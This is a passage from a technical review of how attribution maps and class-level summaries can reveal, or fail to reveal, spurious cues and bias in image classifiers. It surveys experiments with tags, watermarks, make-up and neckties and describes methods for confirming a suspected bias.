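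When the researchers supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV revealed that the model relied on it, with fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. It did not reveal reliance on blur. When they supplied only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between normal models and models that relied on one of these cues, so an engineer who did not think to test the tag would have seen scores that looked normal.

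A method called ACE cuts pictures into segments and groups similar ones, so nobody has to choose the concepts. But the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the pictures Adebayo and colleagues tried, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur. A class-level summary based on automatically found parts would have the same problem, since it cannot rank a part that the segmentation never separates.

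The other alternative ranks the training pictures by their estimated influence on a test result. When the test picture was tagged, the model that relied on the tag had more tagged training pictures at the top of its ranking, which could reveal the cue. The method works only if the engineer happens to choose a tagged test picture and notices what the top training pictures have in common.

### Information that people cannot see

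Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that some explanations may be effective after all. They first criticised the similarity measures. Using simple drawings of shapes, they compared ideal artificial heatmaps with heatmaps of pure noise. The known-cue measure was 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the noise, so a high value does not prove that a map contains any information. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had found a similarity below 0.001 between two images of random noise. The index must therefore depend heavily on how the maps are prepared, which makes fixed thresholds such as 0.75 unreliable.

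Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity measures with a second classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the explained model relies on a spurious cue. For each cue, they trained 100 models that rely on it and 100 normal ones. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type and tested it on explanations from the other 60 models. Its test accuracy is the explainer divergence score, for which chance is 0.5.

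The idea comes from information theory. If $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the explanations of the two groups of models, the lowest loss that any such classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

$$\ell = 1-D_{JS}$$

If both groups produce exactly the same range of explanations, the divergence is 0 and the loss is one bit, the same as for guessing. If their explanations never overlap, the divergence is 1 and the loss can fall to zero. Real classifiers rarely reach this limit, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

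The next table gives the scores for heatmaps made with Integrated Gradients on two collections of computer-drawn shapes. "Unrelated pictures" lack the cue and belong to classes that were not linked to it.

| Planted cue | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, unrelated pictures | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
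| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the picture | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Surprisingly, the classifier was still almost always right on 3dshapes when the pictures had nothing to do with the cue. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in the maps for these pictures that a person could have used. Learning the cue may have changed the network's features so widely that every map carries a trace of it.

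This conflicts less with Adebayo and colleagues' results than the subtitle suggests, because the trace can be in the maps even if people looking at them don't know what to look for. "Unknown" also has a weaker meaning here, since the second classifier was trained on 70 models that relied on the same cue it had to detect. Anyone who can train those models already knows the cue. A better test of unknown cues would train the second classifier on models that rely on squares and stripes, then test it on models that rely on noise. Even from a perfect score, an auditor would learn only that the model has a problem, not whether the problem is lipstick, background colour or something else.

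### Marks on features that carry no information

The false alarms in the X-ray experiment raise a more basic doubt about whether a high attribution score depends on what a model learned at all. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, in three versions. In the first, 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark across the upper part. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it gave no information about the class. The third had no watermarks.

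They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version. The table shows their mean AUC, which measures how well they separate the two animals.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| On half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

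The top row shows that the first group of networks had learned the shortcut, since they did much worse when the watermark no longer indicated a dog. The networks in the middle row did about equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then made maps with five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP. They divided the mean absolute score in the watermark's area by the mean over the whole picture. A ratio of 1 means the area is no more important than the average pixel.

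The ratios centred on 1 for pictures without the watermark and, in all three groups of networks, on 2 for the same pictures with it. The two sets of ratios hardly overlapped, so the watermark stood out on most pictures whether or not it had been informative in training. The highest ratios came from networks trained on pictures without watermarks.

Whether the test picture contained the watermark explained between 45 and 67 percent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the attribution method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2 or 3 percent. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

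Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly follow salience, or how much a feature stands out in the picture. An edge filter, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network, also produced maps in which the watermark stood out.

They then reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of light ones. The pictures contained the same information and the networks learned the task equally well. Yet with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now scored lower than the same area without it. The formula for Integrated Gradients suggests why. It multiplies by the difference between a pixel's value and the baseline, so when the baseline is zero, a pixel near zero gets almost no score however much the network depends on it. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the watermark high scores, perhaps because they respond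 more to edges.

However, marking an uninformative watermark can be correct. A translucent watermark changes the colours of the fur beneath it, and a good network may need to detect the watermark to correct for this. The network would then rely on the watermark, in that changing it changes the output, without having learned a shortcut. Watermarks also influenced the networks trained without them, which did somewhat worse when watermarks appeared (0.871 against 0.898). The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that a bright mark does not reveal a learned shortcut than that the network ignored the marked feature.

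Clark and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the horse experiment of Lapuschkin and colleagues, whose LRP settings they copied. The result does weaken the case for inferring a learned shortcut from a map that marks the tag. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested what happened when they cut out the tag, and that evidence does not depend on the map.

Neither Clark and colleagues nor Adebayo and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, which most of the face studies use. Grad-CAM starts from patterns in a deep layer rather than from pixel values, so reversing the colour code might affect it less, but salient features could still activate many channels in that layer. The size of the effect on faces is unknown. Clark and colleagues also used only one type of network and each method's default settings.

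### A cue that is missing from the picture

An attribution map can also miss a cue because the cue is absent from the image. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the training pictures of sheep. The test pictures had no squares, and the network often classified the sheep in them as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. Anyone looking at this map would think that the network had used the right part of the picture and still misclassified it, when the mistake was due to the missing square.

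Their remedy is to make maps of training pictures instead. Training feature attribution first measures how much a training picture $z$ has to do with a test picture $z'$. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the score is

$$S(z,z')=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z),\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z')\big)$$

Each gradient describes how the loss on one picture changes with the weights. The score is positive if a training step that lowers the loss on one picture also lowers it on the other, and negative if the step raises it on the other. The method then takes the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training picture, which gives a map of the pixels that affect $S$ most. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training picture was a sheep with a red square, and the map was brightest on the square.

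To check the maps, Bacha and George used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They kept the 20 percent of a training picture's pixels that scored highest on its map, replaced the rest with the dataset's mean value, and trained the network on the result for one step. On average, the loss on the test picture fell by 0.078. When they kept a random 20 percent instead, it rose by 0.083. So the marked pixels were more useful than random ones for learning to classify the test picture.

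The sheep example does not show that this elaborate method was necessary. Bacha and George applied Grad-CAM to the test picture but their own method to a training picture, where Grad-CAM might also have marked the red square. The choice of pictures may therefore matter more than the method. A class-level summary made only from clean test pictures could miss a shortcut that the same summary of the training set would show.

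The cat and dog experiment supports this on a larger scale. When the watermark was mostly on dogs and always in the same place, its absence was evidence for a cat. Clark and colleagues therefore expected that maps reflecting what the network had learned would also give that area extra importance in pictures without the watermark, but the maps did not.

CelebA is less exposed to this problem, since its test pictures have much the same label correlations as its training pictures. Bare lips, unlike a missing square, are also still a visible feature that a map can mark. The risk is greater for accessories. If a gender classifier uses the absence of earrings as evidence for Male, a map of a man's face has no earrings to highlight.

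### What people conclude from the maps

In the X-ray and dog study, Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants knew that the model might rely on a spurious cue. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, relying model | Told, normal model | Told, relying model |
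|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group that was unaware of the cue rejected the model that relied on it. Even among people who knew about the cue, only those who saw TCAV scores gave that model a median rating below the neutral 3. The explanations may still have made unaware people less confident in it. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, their median rating was one point lower for the relying model than for the normal one, while people without explanations gave both models a median of 4.

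A study of face recognition had a more discouraging result. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) showed 40 participants LRP maps from a fair model and two biased ones. The fair model was trained on a balanced set of artificial faces. The training data for each biased model showed one group only from the front: dark-skinned faces for one model and light-skinned faces for the other. Each participant made 32 comparisons.

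When the biased model's training data showed dark-skinned faces only from the front, participants chose the fair model 52.8 percent of the time, which is close to chance. In the other pairing, they chose the biased model 58.1 percent of the time (P = 0.005). That test treats all the choices as independent, but each person made many of them, so the evidence that the maps misled people is weaker than the P value suggests. Still, the maps clearly did not help. This kind of bias consists of poses missing from the training data, so it has no location on a face, and a map can only mark parts of the picture it explains.

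People have done better when the cue was large and visible. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments with 1,150 participants, which Fel presents again in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024). In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's answers and attribution maps, then predicted its answers on seven new pictures without maps. If the maps had taught them the model's rule, they should have predicted better than people who had seen only the pictures and answers. The experiments did not test whether participants trusted the model or could name its bias.

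The first experiment used a model that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The model was wrong on half the pictures, so people could not predict its answers by recognizing the animals. In the last round, people without maps predicted 62.9 percent of its answers correctly. Those who had studied Grad-CAM maps got 84.1 percent right, and those with occlusion or SmoothGrad maps got about 78 percent. Occlusion covers parts of a picture and records how the model's score changes. Only these three of the six methods were significantly better than no maps over the whole experiment. A control group saw maps that marked eye-catching areas regardless of the model and got 61.4 percent right, so merely having a map to look at did not help.

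In the second experiment, the model sorted leaves into two plant families that most people cannot tell apart. Maps helped again, but less than they had with the wolves, and different methods worked best. Plain gradient maps, for example, went from among the least useful to among the best.

The third experiment used a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. None of the six methods helped people predict the classifier's answers. Colin and colleagues think the reason is that a map shows where to look but not what to look for. Once a map highlights the background, people can easily tell snow from grass. But when a map marks the ears of both foxes, people still can't tell which ear shape counts for which species. In support of this, the methods were less useful when the marked areas of the two classes looked more alike. A standard measure of how faithful the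 maps were to the model did not predict how useful they were.

The wolf experiment qualifies the conclusion about unknown cues, because participants had to work out the rule from the examples. Conditions were favourable, since the cue filled much of the picture and appeared in the examples they studied, and they could compare the model's answers on several pictures. The lips in a CelebA map are more like the foxes' ears, because every face has lips and marking them does not distinguish lipstick from a smile.

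### What averaging can correct

Most of these tests concern maps of single pictures, while a class-level summary combines many. Averaging removes some of the errors but leaves others as they are. Suppose that the score of the lips on picture $i$ is

$$A_i=r+b+e_i$$

where $r$ is the score that would correctly describe the model's reliance, $b$ is an error that occurs on every picture, and $e_i$ is noise that differs between pictures and has a mean of zero. The average over $n$ pictures is

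$$\bar{A}=r+b+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i$$

If the noise is independent across pictures and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the last term has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The error $b$ does not depend on $n$.

Suppose a model ignores the lips, so $r$ is 0, and an attribution method adds 0.3 to their score because they stand out from the skin. Let $\sigma$ be 1.

| Pictures averaged | Expected score of the lips | Standard deviation from noise |
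|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

Nobody could distinguish 0.3 from noise on a single face, but in the average over 10,000 faces the lips would be a clear bright patch. The averaged map would look more trustworthy than any individual map, even though its central claim would be wrong. A stable average, like the one John and colleagues obtained after 1,000 photographs, shows that the noise has gone but gives no information about $b$.

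Clark and colleagues came close to testing this directly. For each training version and attribution method, they combined the maps of all the watermarked test pictures and extracted the pattern that explained most of their variation. Like an average, this pattern summarises many maps in one picture. The watermark was clearly visible in every case, even for networks trained without watermarks.

Noise does not always shrink as fast as the formula suggests. Photographs from the same event have similar lighting, and all the maps from one network share any accidents of its training. If the errors on any two pictures have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

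$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the errors on different pictures have a correlation of only 0.04, the standard deviation of their average never falls below $0.2\sigma$, however many pictures are used. Serianni and colleagues trained 20 networks from different starting weights and averaged the results, which removes some of this shared error but not any error that the attribution method introduces in every run.

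Subtracting one model's average from another's can remove $b$ if $b$ is the same for both. In the cat and dog experiment, the maps of networks with an informative watermark differed slightly but consistently from those of networks with an uninformative one. If training explains 2 percent of the variation between two groups of equal size, their means are about 0.29 standard deviations apart. A difference that small is invisible in a single pair of maps, but averaging can reveal it. With 100 independent maps from each group, the difference is about twice the standard error, and with 1,000 it is more than six times the standard error.

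Subtracting a comparison model's scores only works if that model was trained on data in which the cue is present but uninformative. Networks that had never seen the watermark gave it higher scores than networks that had learned the shortcut, so subtracting the average score of the first group would have given the watermark a negative score in the second. Someone must already have named the cue to build a suitable comparison dataset.

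A summary has one advantage for an auditor who has no particular bias in mind: it can cover every picture. If a cue appears in 2 percent of the pictures, an auditor who looks at 20 random maps has a 67 percent chance of never seeing it. A summary of the whole class includes those pictures, although averaging dilutes the cue to a fiftieth of its strength. If no picture contains the cue, as with the sheep, averaging more maps shows the sheep more clearly but doesn't reveal the cue.

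For aligned faces, a simple check would be to run an edge filter over the same photographs and average the results. The eyes and mouth have strong edges in nearly the same place on every face, so they would probably be bright in that average too. If a classifier's average map looked much the same, it would give little reason to suspect that the classifier uses make-up or any other cue. A map that differed from the edge average would give more reason to suspect this, although the difference could still come from the attribution method.

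TCAV is the only explanation in these user studies that already summarizes a whole class, giving each concept one score. It was also the only one that led people to reject a model relying on a spurious cue, and only when they knew about the cue. Unlike TCAV, an average face map does not require anyone to choose concepts beforehand, but nobody in these studies tested whether people could use one to find a bias they had not been warned about.

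## How can a bias suggested by a class summary be confirmed?

An auditor's average map for Male might show a bright patch on the lips. The patch could come from lipstick, from smiles, or from an attribution method that favours strong edges. Further tests can distinguish these causes, and the ones that take the least work don't require a classifier.

### Look at the data first

A table of label correlations shows whether Male and Wearing_Lipstick are correlated. But it covers only labelled attributes, and CelebA has no labels for eye make-up or background colour. A class-level summary can draw attention to such features because it shows where the evidence lies, whether or not a label exists. The auditor can then label the suspected feature and check its correlation with the class too.

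In *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023) checked whether glasses were linked to gender in a collection of 58,658 photographs of faces. They trained a glasses detector, ran it over the collection and found glasses on 11.2 percent of the men and 1.4 percent of the women. In photographs of skin lesions, they found black frames, the dark borders that some instruments leave on the picture, around 26 percent of the malignant lesions and 5 percent of the benign ones. The ratio between the two shares is 7.8 for glasses and 5.0 for frames. But the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), calculated from their counts, is lower for glasses (0.20) than for frames (0.29), because most men in the collection have no glasses either.

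Labelling one feature at a time works only if the auditor already suspects that feature. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) searches a dataset for many features at once. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the internal values of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The autoencoder rewrites these values as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. Each entry tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as sand or a turtle's shell, and counts as a concept.

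For each class $y$, the method then has to separate concepts that define the class from those that merely accompany it. It covers the part of the picture where concept $c$ appears, then does the reverse and shows only that part. If $P$ is CLIP's similarity between a picture and the name of the class, the two measures are

$$N=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x\ \text{without}\ c)},\qquad S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\frac{P(y\mid x\ \text{with only}\ c)}{P(y\mid x)}$$

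Suppose a picture of a sea turtle has a similarity of 0.30, which falls to 0.20 without the shell and to 0.27 with only the shell. Then $N$ is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, $S$ is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9, and the shell's score is their mean, 1.2. If the similarity is 0.29 without the beach and 0.15 with only the beach, the beach scores about 0.77. Concepts that score well above the class average are "target" concepts, and the rest are "context" concepts. A context concept becomes a "bias" concept if its average activation in the class is more than one standard deviation above that of the other context concepts.

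Choi and Lim found that about 75 percent of the pictures in ImageNet's leatherback sea turtle class show a beach and only 15 percent are underwater. They also found that mannequins often appear with necklaces and that ice rinks are often in New York. To check the method on known biases, they retrieved the ten test pictures in which a suspected concept was most active and counted how many had the known biased attribute. On CelebA and Waterbirds, all of these pictures had it, but two earlier methods that train a classifier did equally well. On NICO++, a harder collection of objects in varied settings, 73 to 74 percent had it, compared with at most 67 percent for the earlier methods.

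For faces, the division into target and bias concepts has two weaknesses. First, CLIP may have learned the same associations as the dataset. If covering the lips lowers CLIP's score for "woman", lipstick could be classed as a target concept instead of a bias. Second, the rule for bias concepts compares a concept with others in the same class, not with the same concept in other classes. A feature of nearly every face, such as an eyebrow, could therefore qualify as a bias for both men and women. An auditor should compare a concept's activation between the classes before calling it a bias. Even then, the result describes the images, and a classifier trained on them may not use the concept.

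### Name the feature

The next step is to identify the feature behind the bright patch. Users can narrow down the candidates by looking at FaceX's image patches, while *Visual-TCAV* gives each candidate a score. For *Visual-TCAV*, the user collects pictures with and without a concept, such as lipstick. For each channel in a chosen layer, the method subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, which gives the channel's weight $p_i$ for the concept. Combining a new picture's feature maps using these weights produces a concept map $M$, which shows where the network detects lipstick.

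The method then uses Integrated Gradients to give each cell of each channel a share $G_i$ of the class score. With negative values removed and everything rescaled, the score of the concept is

$$a=\sum_{\text{cells}} M\sum_i p_i\,G_i$$

Suppose two channels are active in the cell over the mouth, with shares of 0.3 and 0.1. If their weights are 1 and 0.2 for lipstick but 0.1 and 1 for smiling, and both concept maps equal 1 there, lipstick scores 0.32 and smiling 0.13. A Grad-CAM map would only highlight the mouth. For a class-level summary, the method averages each concept's scores over, say, 200 pictures of the class. The average includes only pictures where the concept appears, so the concept's score does not depend on how common it is.

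In a CelebA gender classifier, lipstick and beards both contributed significantly to the predictions, while the Grad-CAM maps of different faces looked very similar. However, the example pictures for lipstick were CelebA faces with and without it. Because lipstick and gender are strongly correlated, the difference between the two groups would include long hair, eye make-up and everything else that distinguishes the women from the men. Comparing women with lipstick to women without it would remove most of this problem.

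The method did well in a test with letter tags added to the pictures. *Visual-TCAV* trained networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with the matching letter on between 0 and 100 percent of the pictures, and tested them on pictures with the wrong letter. As the cucumber networks came to depend on the tags, the score for the cucumber fell and the score for the misleading tag rose. TCAV, which counts only the direction of each effect, gave both high scores.

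The network trained on fully tagged pictures classified every picture without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". The "Z" correctly scored almost nothing for the zebra class, but the score of a visible concept cannot show that the network was using the absence of two others.

The experimenters also asked GPT-5 to judge from an explanation whether the object or the tag had mattered more. It was right 98 percent of the time with *Visual-TCAV*, 72 percent with Grad-CAM and 66 percent with Integrated Gradients. The comparison was uneven, because only *Visual-TCAV* gave GPT-5 separate maps and scores for the object and the tag.

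An auditor who has no candidate biases to test can look for them in the classifier's mistakes. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, cut pictures into patches and break the network's activations on them into about ten recurring patterns per class, which serve as concepts. They then change the activations for misclassified pictures in the direction that would correct the answer, without changing the network's weights. A blond man whom the classifier calls "not blond" already has blond hair, so if the correction adds the long-hair concept, long hair is probably a spurious cue. Similarly, the correction may remove that concept for a dark-haired woman whom the classifier calls blond.

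Let $m_k$ and $m'_k$ be the shares of missed pictures in which concept $k$ is active before and after the change, and $f_k$ and $f'_k$ the same shares for false alarms. The bias score is

$$S_k=\tfrac12\big[(m'_k-m_k)+(f_k-f'_k)\big]$$

If the change raises a concept's share from 10 to 80 percent on the missed pictures and lowers it from 90 to 40 percent on the false alarms, the score is 0.6. Vitry and colleagues treat any concept that scores above 0.55 as a bias concept.

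On Waterbirds, the method found vegetation for land birds and open water for waterbirds. The concepts for blond hair in CelebA were more mixed. One combined lips with facial hair, and another responded to dark or blue backgrounds. Others covered hair texture, eyes and eye make-up, or the forehead and hairline. None had an MCC above 0.4 with gender. The background concept reached 0.318, which supports Delzer and Bender's suspicion that background colour was a real cue in their blond-hair experiment.

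Removing the suspected concepts from the activations raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 43.4 to 53.8 percent, while overall accuracy fell only from 95.3 to 94.9 percent. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9 to 63.8 percent. Removing the same number of random concepts slightly lowered accuracy on Waterbirds. On CelebA, random removal gave an average worst-group accuracy of 45.4 percent, but with a spread of 17.9 points, so the evidence that the right concepts were found is weaker for CelebA.

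One of the supposed bias concepts for "blond" consisted of patches of blond hair. Vitry and colleagues think it may capture the length of the hair rather than its colour. Labelling errors could also explain it, since Wu and colleagues' annotators did not always agree on who was blond. If a face labelled blond actually has brown hair, the "correction" has to add blond hair, and the method will wrongly classify this proper evidence as a spurious cue.

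*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) finds candidate biases without existing pictures. A language model fills the gap in "a picture of a ___", an image generator draws the result, and the classifier scores it. Over many rounds, the system adjusts the language model's input until the chosen word produces pictures that score highly for the class. For a CelebA classifier of blond hair, four runs produced the words "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

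Two of these words suggest that the classifier associates blond hair with women. But they could also appear because the image generator often produces blond hair when prompted for a woman. Generating images of dark-haired women and blond men would help to separate the two explanations.

Carnemolla and colleagues used the words to sort the training pictures into groups, then retrained the classifier with a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy was 91.3 percent, compared with 47.7 percent for ordinary training, while average accuracy fell from 94.9 to 91.7 percent. Sorting and retraining required the dataset, although finding the words did not.

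DEXTER also writes a report on each class by generating 50 pictures, then having a language model caption them and describe possible biases. Carnemolla and colleagues tried this on classifiers that tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. In one training set, they deliberately overrepresented men among the young and women among the old. The report on the young class mentioned a "slight focus" on men, but only after warning about skin tone and idealised faces, biases they had not planted. People who knew about the planted bias rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average. An auditor who did not know about it would have had three possible biases to test.

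### Change the feature and watch the output

The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on a feature is to change that feature. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch, 2020) went from a class-level explanation to such a test. It adapted SpRAy to cluster the attribution maps together with the pictures, because maps alone tend to be grouped by location, and a ruler and a dark spot can end up in the same cluster if both are at the bottom of the picture. For a classifier of skin lesions, this produced four clusters. Two were based on the lesion's appearance, one contained mostly pictures with black frames, and the last contained light lesions, often with a ruler.

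This suggested two possible sources of bias, frames and rulers. Removing either cleanly from a photograph is difficult, so the researchers inserted them into 884 pictures instead. As a control, they also inserted a red circle, which never occurs in the data. The table shows the change in the classifier's score, in percentage points.

| Inserted feature | Average change, malignant | Average change, benign | Largest change |
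|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 30.8 | 32.0 | 63.7 |
| Ruler | 2.2 | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| Red circle | 2.3 | 1.5 | 15.5 |

Adding the frame changed 197 diagnoses from benign to malignant without changing the lesion. The ruler had about as much effect as the meaningless red circle, so the test confirmed that the classifier relied on the frame but gave little support for reliance on the ruler. Without the circle for comparison, a shift of one or two points might have looked like weak reliance on rulers.

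In their later study, Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues repeated the test on three networks and added glasses to faces. The next table gives the share of predictions that changed.

| Network | Frame on lesion | Ruler on lesion | Glasses on face |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 25.6% | 1.9% | 7.8% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 6.9% |
| Vision Transformer | 66.6% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

The Vision Transformer was the most sensitive of the three networks to frames and the least sensitive to glasses. All three had learned from the same pictures, so these differences could not have been predicted from counts in the data. Rulers were somewhat more common on malignant lesions in the labelled sample, but most of the predictions that changed went from malignant to benign, the opposite of what the counts would suggest. The sample may not match the training data exactly, which could explain the mismatch.

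Between 79 and 90 percent of the changes caused by glasses were from female to male. This fits the higher share of men with glasses, but glasses also cover the eyes, and some of the inserted pairs were sunglasses. If the networks used eye make-up as evidence for "female", hiding it could have had the same effect, and the experiment had no control for this. Covering the eyes with a plain patch of the same shape, or adding thin frames with clear lenses, would help separate the two effects.

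Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automated both the search for features a classifier might rely on and the test of whether it does. Their agent, SAIA, is a language model that can generate and edit pictures, run them through a classifier and read the scores. It proposes a feature, tests it and writes down a conclusion. It then generates new pictures of the same kind of object with and without the feature. If the classifier's scores for the two sets don't differ enough, SAIA revises its conclusion and starts again. Most runs took two to four rounds.

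To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 recognition systems, each with a known dependence of one of 18 kinds. Each system combines an object detector with a second model that checks for a condition, such as a beach behind a bird, and lowers the score if the condition is missing. SAIA's conclusions predicted the systems' scores better than the conclusions of similar agents that did not check their own work. SAIA did less well when the dependence went against common associations, for example when an apron detector gave higher scores for men. Li and colleagues suspect that associations the language model has learned limit the hypotheses it generates.

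SAIA also often missed alternative cues. When a system required two features together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA found both in four out of five cases. When either feature was enough, it found both in only one out of five, probably because it stopped after the first success. A gender classifier that accepts lipstick, eye make-up or long hair as evidence would be such a case. An auditor who has confirmed one cue should therefore remove it and keep searching.

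Li and colleagues also tested widely used models. CLIP's scores for "teacher" depended on a classroom in the background, and a YOLOv8 model trained for self-driving cars recognised pedestrians partly by the crosswalk. Li and colleagues leave it to the people who use the model to judge whether such a dependence does harm.

### Compare the groups

Two classifiers can have the same class-level summary and the same overall accuracy but treat a group very differently. In an invented example, two classifiers of blond hair are tested on 20,000 faces and have identical average maps, with a bright patch on the hair.

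| Group | Faces | First classifier correct | Second classifier correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 200 | 180 (90%) | 90 (45%) |
| Blond women | 2,400 | 2,160 (90%) | 2,250 (94%) |
| Other men | 7,600 | 7,350 (97%) | 7,350 (97%) |
| Other women | 9,800 | 9,310 (95%) | 9,310 (95%) |
| All | 20,000 | 19,000 (95%) | 19,000 (95%) |

The second classifier misses 90 more blond men and recognises 90 more blond women, so the totals are the same. It might use hair length where the first uses hair colour, and either would produce a bright patch in the same place. Even if its maps for blond men looked quite different, they would make up only 1 percent of the average.

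Real classifiers come close to this contrast. In the CelebA comparison that Carnemolla and colleagues report, ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 94.9 percent and a worst-group accuracy of 47.7 percent. Training that used known groups and concentrated on the group with the highest loss reached 93.3 percent on average and 90.0 percent for the worst group.

The rare group is also the hardest to measure. CelebA's usual test set has only 180 blond men, according to Vitry and colleagues. With so few, the margin of error is about 7 points for a measured accuracy of 45 percent and about 4 points for 90 percent. Chance could therefore explain a gap of 3 or 4 points, but not one of 45.

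Wrong labels can distort the measured accuracy more. Suppose that in the invented test set, the labellers had also marked 1 percent of the 7,600 other men as blond. The group labelled as blond men would then contain 76 mislabelled faces along with the 200 correct ones, and a classifier that recognised hair colour perfectly would appear to be right on only 72 percent of the group. Before concluding that a classifier fails on a rare group, an auditor should look through the pictures it got wrong, which takes little time when there are about a hundred.

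Low accuracy shows that the classifier does worse on the group, but the reason may still be unclear. If the second classifier also missed blond women with short hair, hair length would be a better explanation than gender itself. If it recognised them well, the auditor would have to look for another cue, such as make-up or facial hair.

Many datasets have no labels for the groups, so Choi and Lim used their concepts to form them. They sorted ImageNet's test pictures by whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than usual for the class. Across 34 networks, accuracy was generally highest when both concepts were strong and lowest when both were weak. It was also lower when only the bias concept was strong than when only the target concept was, so the networks lost more accuracy when the object was hard to see than when its usual surroundings were missing.

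### Retrain and check again

If a correlation in the training data caused the model's reliance on a feature, weakening that correlation and retraining should reduce the reliance. Serianni and colleagues varied the correlation of blond and wavy hair with Male, but they measured the effect only with attribution maps. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues measured it with the model's predictions. They inserted glasses into random training pictures of both men and women, so that glasses were less correlated with gender, and then repeated the insertion test.

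Adding glasses to a quarter of the training pictures lowered the share of changed predictions from 7.8 to 2.0 percent for DenseNet121, and its performance on unaltered faces stayed the same. Adding frames to half the training pictures of skin lesions lowered the share from 25.6 to 0.7 percent. However, EfficientNet-B2's F1 score on unaltered lesions fell from 86.6 to 79.1 percent with this training, although the abstract describes the increase in errors as negligible.

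These drops show that the networks had learned the reliance from the training data and could unlearn it, but not that the insertion test measured gender cues correctly. A network that has seen many artificial glasses in training may learn to ignore them but still be affected by real glasses. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues reduced this problem by testing with different glasses, but those were also pasted on.

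FaceX's class-level summary changed when a model was made fairer by training with FLAC, but that was a single case. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues compared several debiasing methods in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*. They trained networks to recognise smiles, using subsets of CelebA in which Smiling was correlated with Wearing_Necktie. They then applied each method to the trained networks and tested the debiased networks on faces without this correlation.

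They measured fairness by equalized odds, which compares people with and without neckties. If TPR is the share of smiling faces that the network recognises and FPR is the share of unsmiling faces that it wrongly calls smiling, the gap is

$$\max\big(|\mathrm{TPR}_{1}-\mathrm{TPR}_{0}|,\ |\mathrm{FPR}_{1}-\mathrm{FPR}_{0}|\big)$$

where 1 stands for people with a necktie and 0 for people without. If the network recognises 70 percent of smiles above a necktie and 90 percent of the others, and the false alarm rates are 10 and 5 percent, the gap is 0.20. A gap of 0 means equal treatment by this measure.

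Each summary averages LRP maps over 128 faces with the same combination of smile and necktie, and a rectangle marks the necktie area. In the original network, this area clearly affected the prediction. On smiling people with neckties, it was evidence against a smile.

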